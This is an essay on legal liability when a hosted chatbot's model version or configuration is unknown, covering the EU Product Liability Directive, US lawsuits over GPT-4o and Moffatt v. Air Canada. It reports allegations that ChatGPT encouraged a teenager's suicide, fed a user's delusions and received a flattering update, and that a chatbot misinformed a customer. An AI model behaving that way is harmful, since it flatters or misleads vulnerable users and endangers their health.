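Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient. To find the cause, an expert would ask the same system the same question many times and see how often it makes the mistake. If nobody knows which version answered the patient, she may test a version that never makes that mistake.

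A company's duty to prevent the harm depends largely on what it controlled and what it should have known. A developer that retrains a model should expect that the model's refusals may have weakened, but a deployer that never heard of the change can argue that it had no reason to test again. If the version is unknown, a court may be unable to tell whether the model changed before the harm, and therefore whose conduct it should examine.

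A claimant who is right about both may still be unable to prove it, because the companies she might sue hold the records. The deployer can blame the host's copy, the host can blame the developer's weights, and the developer can say that it never served the answer.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The victim could not show whose shot it was, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. This reasoning would help someone injured by one of two hosts if both had been careless, but not if only one had served an unsafe copy, since the other had done nothing wrong.

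### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from December 9 in the original text.

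The Directive treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that builds a chatbot on a hosted model is therefore the chatbot's manufacturer. The hosted model is probably a *related service*, a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and the Directive counts related services as components. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the product and from the manufacturer of a defective component, and each can be liable for the full amount.

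Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of private data, or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. If a changed hiring tool unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has to rely on other laws.

The Directive also excludes information, so a chatbot's maker may argue that a wrong answer is only information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A claimant could reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the answer. The claimant's reading seems better, since the Directive expressly covers AI systems, but courts will have to settle it.

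#### Updates and modified copies

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates and consenting to updates from someone else. A developer that changes a model's weights without changing its name therefore remains liable for the new version. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective, but not which update introduced the fault.

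Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better version follows, although a court can take a recall into account. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A hosted model's natural equivalent of a series is its configuration. Without a record of that configuration, a second victim would struggle to show that she had used the system that harmed the first.

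A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then offers it becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

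A 4-bit copy could meet both conditions if it gives more dangerous answers than the original, but not if it behaves the same way. The host may never have measured whether it does. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on a company's own data could also make the company liable as a manufacturer.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a large company that gives away a model's weights and profits from related services.

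The version can determine which law applies. A chatbot launched in November 2026 falls under the 1985 directive. If the maker substantially modifies it through an update in January 2027, it counts as a new product and the new rules apply. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that any update might have this effect, but the new directive's text supports this only for substantial modifications.

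#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order can cover documents the defendant has to compile first, such as a list of the configurations it served each day. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

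The Directive also lets courts presume some facts, although the defendant can rebut each presumption:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Value when the version is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | High if the defendant has version records |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage | A defect | High if those rules required a log and there was none |
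| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect | Low for a wrong answer that sounds plausible |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Low until she has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | High, but she needs some evidence of likelihood |

Under the disclosure rules, a defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that never recorded the configuration has no record to withhold. The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. Until then, a company with poor records may be better off in court than one whose detailed logs reveal an untested change.

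The presumption for excessive difficulty reduces this advantage. It applies "in particular" to technical or scientific complexity, so it could also cover other obstacles, such as a missing model version. Courts may or may not treat poor record-keeping as such an obstacle.

### How far EU countries have got

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated November 3, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Reed Smith gives the number of the act that Lithuania's parliament adopted in June, so its count is probably right. Germany published its law on October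 27, bringing the total to at least four.

Many countries will probably be late in passing laws to implement the Directive. Until a country does so, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive alone to sue a company, because a directive binds governments.

The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence even if they are not parties to the lawsuit. Someone who sues a chatbot's maker could therefore ask for records from the company that hosts it. The host can refuse to reveal its trade secrets. If it discloses nothing, the court will not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only when the defendant fails to disclose evidence.

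The court order comes only after a lawsuit has begun. Germany's consumer federation asked for a right to evidence before suing, at a hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one, since companies that expect a court order have a reason to hand over evidence early. His argument is weaker when several companies might have served the answer, because the victim then needs the records to decide whom to sue, and a host may delete its logs before she finds out.

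National laws may also differ on how much a claimant must show. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the condition on difficulty of proof, which would help claimants. Reed Smith notes that the Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary this threshold.

In the UK, the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products in October 2026. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and its final report is due in late 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026)).

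### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In the United States, people harmed by a chatbot mostly rely on state law. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A strict product liability claim doesn't require proof of carelessness, but they must show that the design was defective or the warning inadequate, and the chatbot must count as a product.

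The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. His parents sued in San Francisco in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to launch the model before a rival product from Google. In an amended complaint, they also allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide in May 2024 and February 2025. These allegations are not court findings.

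In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a blog post on the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That statement was about ChatGPT in general and conceded nothing about this case.

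OpenAI began releasing its flattering update on April 24, too late to have influenced Adam. But he had used ChatGPT since the previous autumn, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o more than once in that time. The text of the saved conversations is not enough to identify which version wrote it. To rely on the allegation about rushed testing, his parents have to connect tests from before May 2024 to a system that OpenAI had since changed. To rely on the relaxed rules, they have to show that the model he used followed them, since a published rule does not prove how a model behaved.

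In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge can deal with their common questions, but it did not decide who is right. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". If the court accepts that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims would probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

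An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, gives plaintiffs some support. National Law Review writes that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. Both descriptions have some basis, because in 2025 the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

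In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. On April 13, 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case merely because his mother's estate was suing in state court. The ruling, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, calls the model "GPT-o4", presumably a slip for GPT-4o. OpenAI also had a model named o4-mini at the time, so such a slip could lead an expert to examine the wrong model.

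The choice of court can also determine how a jury may use a later update. Federal rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a design defect. California's state courts also exclude such improvements as proof of negligence but admit them in strict liability cases. If OpenAI made a model safer after someone's death, a plaintiff with a strict liability claim in California state court could present the new version as evidence that a safer design had been possible.

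*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight more lawsuits from state attorneys general and five more from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. In a suit filed earlier in the year, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

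### An airline and its chatbot

The cases against OpenAI concern a company that makes its own model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a claim against a company that had put a chatbot on its website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not allow applications after travel.

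Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. Moffatt won even though the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. He did not need to know which software had produced the mistake, because he had a screenshot of the answer and his claim was that the airline had misinformed him.

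The Moffatt ruling does not bind other courts, and the loss was small and easy to trace to the answer. The ruling also left open whether the airline could recover the money from a software supplier. A deployer trying to do so needs evidence that was not necessary for Moffatt's claim.

### What contracts say about changes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 disclaimed most warranties and generally limited the company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, as is common in cloud software. Both companies promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but made no comparable promise for claims that an answer had injured a user.

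Under such a limit, a clinic that pays its provider $20,000 a year and owes a patient $500,000 could recover at most $20,000 from the provider. Promises about versions also offer limited protection. Anthropic's promise, for example, does not cover the safety classifiers, which may be what protects the patient.

These terms do not reduce what an injured person can claim under the EU Directive, because Article 15 forbids contracts from limiting liability to that person. They affect how the companies divide the cost afterwards. The Directive lets a small software company agree with its customer that the customer won't seek to recover the cost of a defective component from it.

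Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts assign responsibility for safety-related updates and give them the information they would need to defend a claim. For a hosted model, a deployer could ask for these terms:

| Term | Use after an accident |
|---|---|
| A fixed configuration, including precision, system prompt and filters | An undisclosed change becomes a breach of contract |
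| Notice of changes, with the old version available during retesting | The deployer can find a problem before users do |
| A configuration hash with every answer | The deployer can identify the system that answered |
| Storage of old configurations and help in lawsuits | An expert can run the same system again |
| Compensation for injuries caused by unannounced changes, above the usual limit | The deployer can recover more than its fees |

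A hospital group or bank may be able to get some of these. A small company that accepts standard terms online usually can't, although it can choose a host, such as Together AI, that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs its models.

### Who should bear the risk

One view is that the developer should pay for the harm, because it controls the training and updates and usually knows most about the model's weaknesses. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government gives a similar reason for its new law, which is that manufacturers who keep control through updates can still prevent faults after a product has left the factory. But a developer that publishes its weights may not know who serves them or at what precision. Making it pay for harm caused by strangers' copies would discourage open releases without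 preventing many accidents. This objection is weak when the developer changes a model on its own service.

The case for holding the host responsible is strong when it chooses a cheaper copy, because it keeps the savings and can compare the copy with the original. But a host serves thousands of customers and may not know that one of them gives medical advice, where a small loss of accuracy that might be harmless in a recipe app could be dangerous. The host could still tell customers about the change and let them judge, which would take little effort.

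The deployer chose to use the model for health advice and knows who its users are. It could pin a version and retest it regularly. At the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, 765 test prompts a day would cost about $1,000 a year, excluding grading, so cost is a weak excuse for a company of any size. A deployer can more reasonably object that it can pin only what the provider allows, and that a test does not cover changes made after it runs.

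The EU's solution is fairer to victims than placing the whole risk on one of the three. An injured person can recover the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, is a useful guide for dividing it. When the version is unknown, that party will often be the host, because it could have stored a short hash with each answer. If the host returned the hash and the deployer discarded it, the deployer should bear the cost of the missing evidence.

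### A health chatbot with only a name in its log

Suppose a German company tests an open-weight model at 16 bits in March 2027 and launches a health chatbot that uses the model through a host. In May, the host starts moving its machines to a 4-bit copy without telling anyone. In June, a user with flu asks whether she can take paracetamol with her cold remedy, which already contains it. The 4-bit copy answers and misses the double dose, and she suffers liver damage. The company logged the question, the answer and the model's name.

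She has a good claim against the company under the new law. Her question and the answer are strong evidence of a defect, since people can reasonably expect a health app to notice a common double dose. The company cannot rely on its successful test in March, because the Directive removes the defence for later defects in software under its control. The company would probably fail if it argued that it never agreed to the 4-bit copy, because it presented the host's service as part of its own product.

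The missing configuration matters more when the company tries to recover the money from the host. Suppose the host's records show that 30% of requests that day went to the 4-bit copy, but not which ones. Experts put the question to both copies thousands of times and get the dangerous answer 0.5% of the time from the original and 2% from the 4-bit copy. If *s* is the share of requests that went to the 4-bit copy, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates, the probability that the switch caused this answer is

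*P* = *s*(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / [*sp*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *s*)*p*<sub>1</sub>].

With *s* = 0.3, this gives 0.0045/0.0095, or about 47%. That would fall just short in an American civil court, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. A German court normally requires even more certainty, and the Directive's presumptions apply to claims by injured people, not to suits between companies.

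If the developer released the weights commercially and the user sues it too, it would also have trouble showing that someone else's copy had answered, because most requests that day went to the developer's original weights.

Now suppose the host had returned a correct hash of the configuration with the answer, and the log had recorded it. The hash identifies the 4-bit copy, so *s* = 1 and the probability rises to 75%. An American court could now find that the switch caused the harm. A German court might still want more, but the company would have a much stronger case, especially if its contract had required 16-bit weights. The developer could show that the answer came from a copy made outside its control. The host might count as the manufacturer of a substantially modified model, because the 4-bit copy made a dangerous error four times as often.

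The hash could also count against the company. It differs from the one recorded during the March test, and an automatic comparison would have revealed the switch in May. If the user also sued for negligence, she could argue that the company had the warning in its own log and ignored it. She does not need that argument under the Directive. The hash mainly helps her by strengthening her claim against the host, which would matter most if the chatbot company could not pay.
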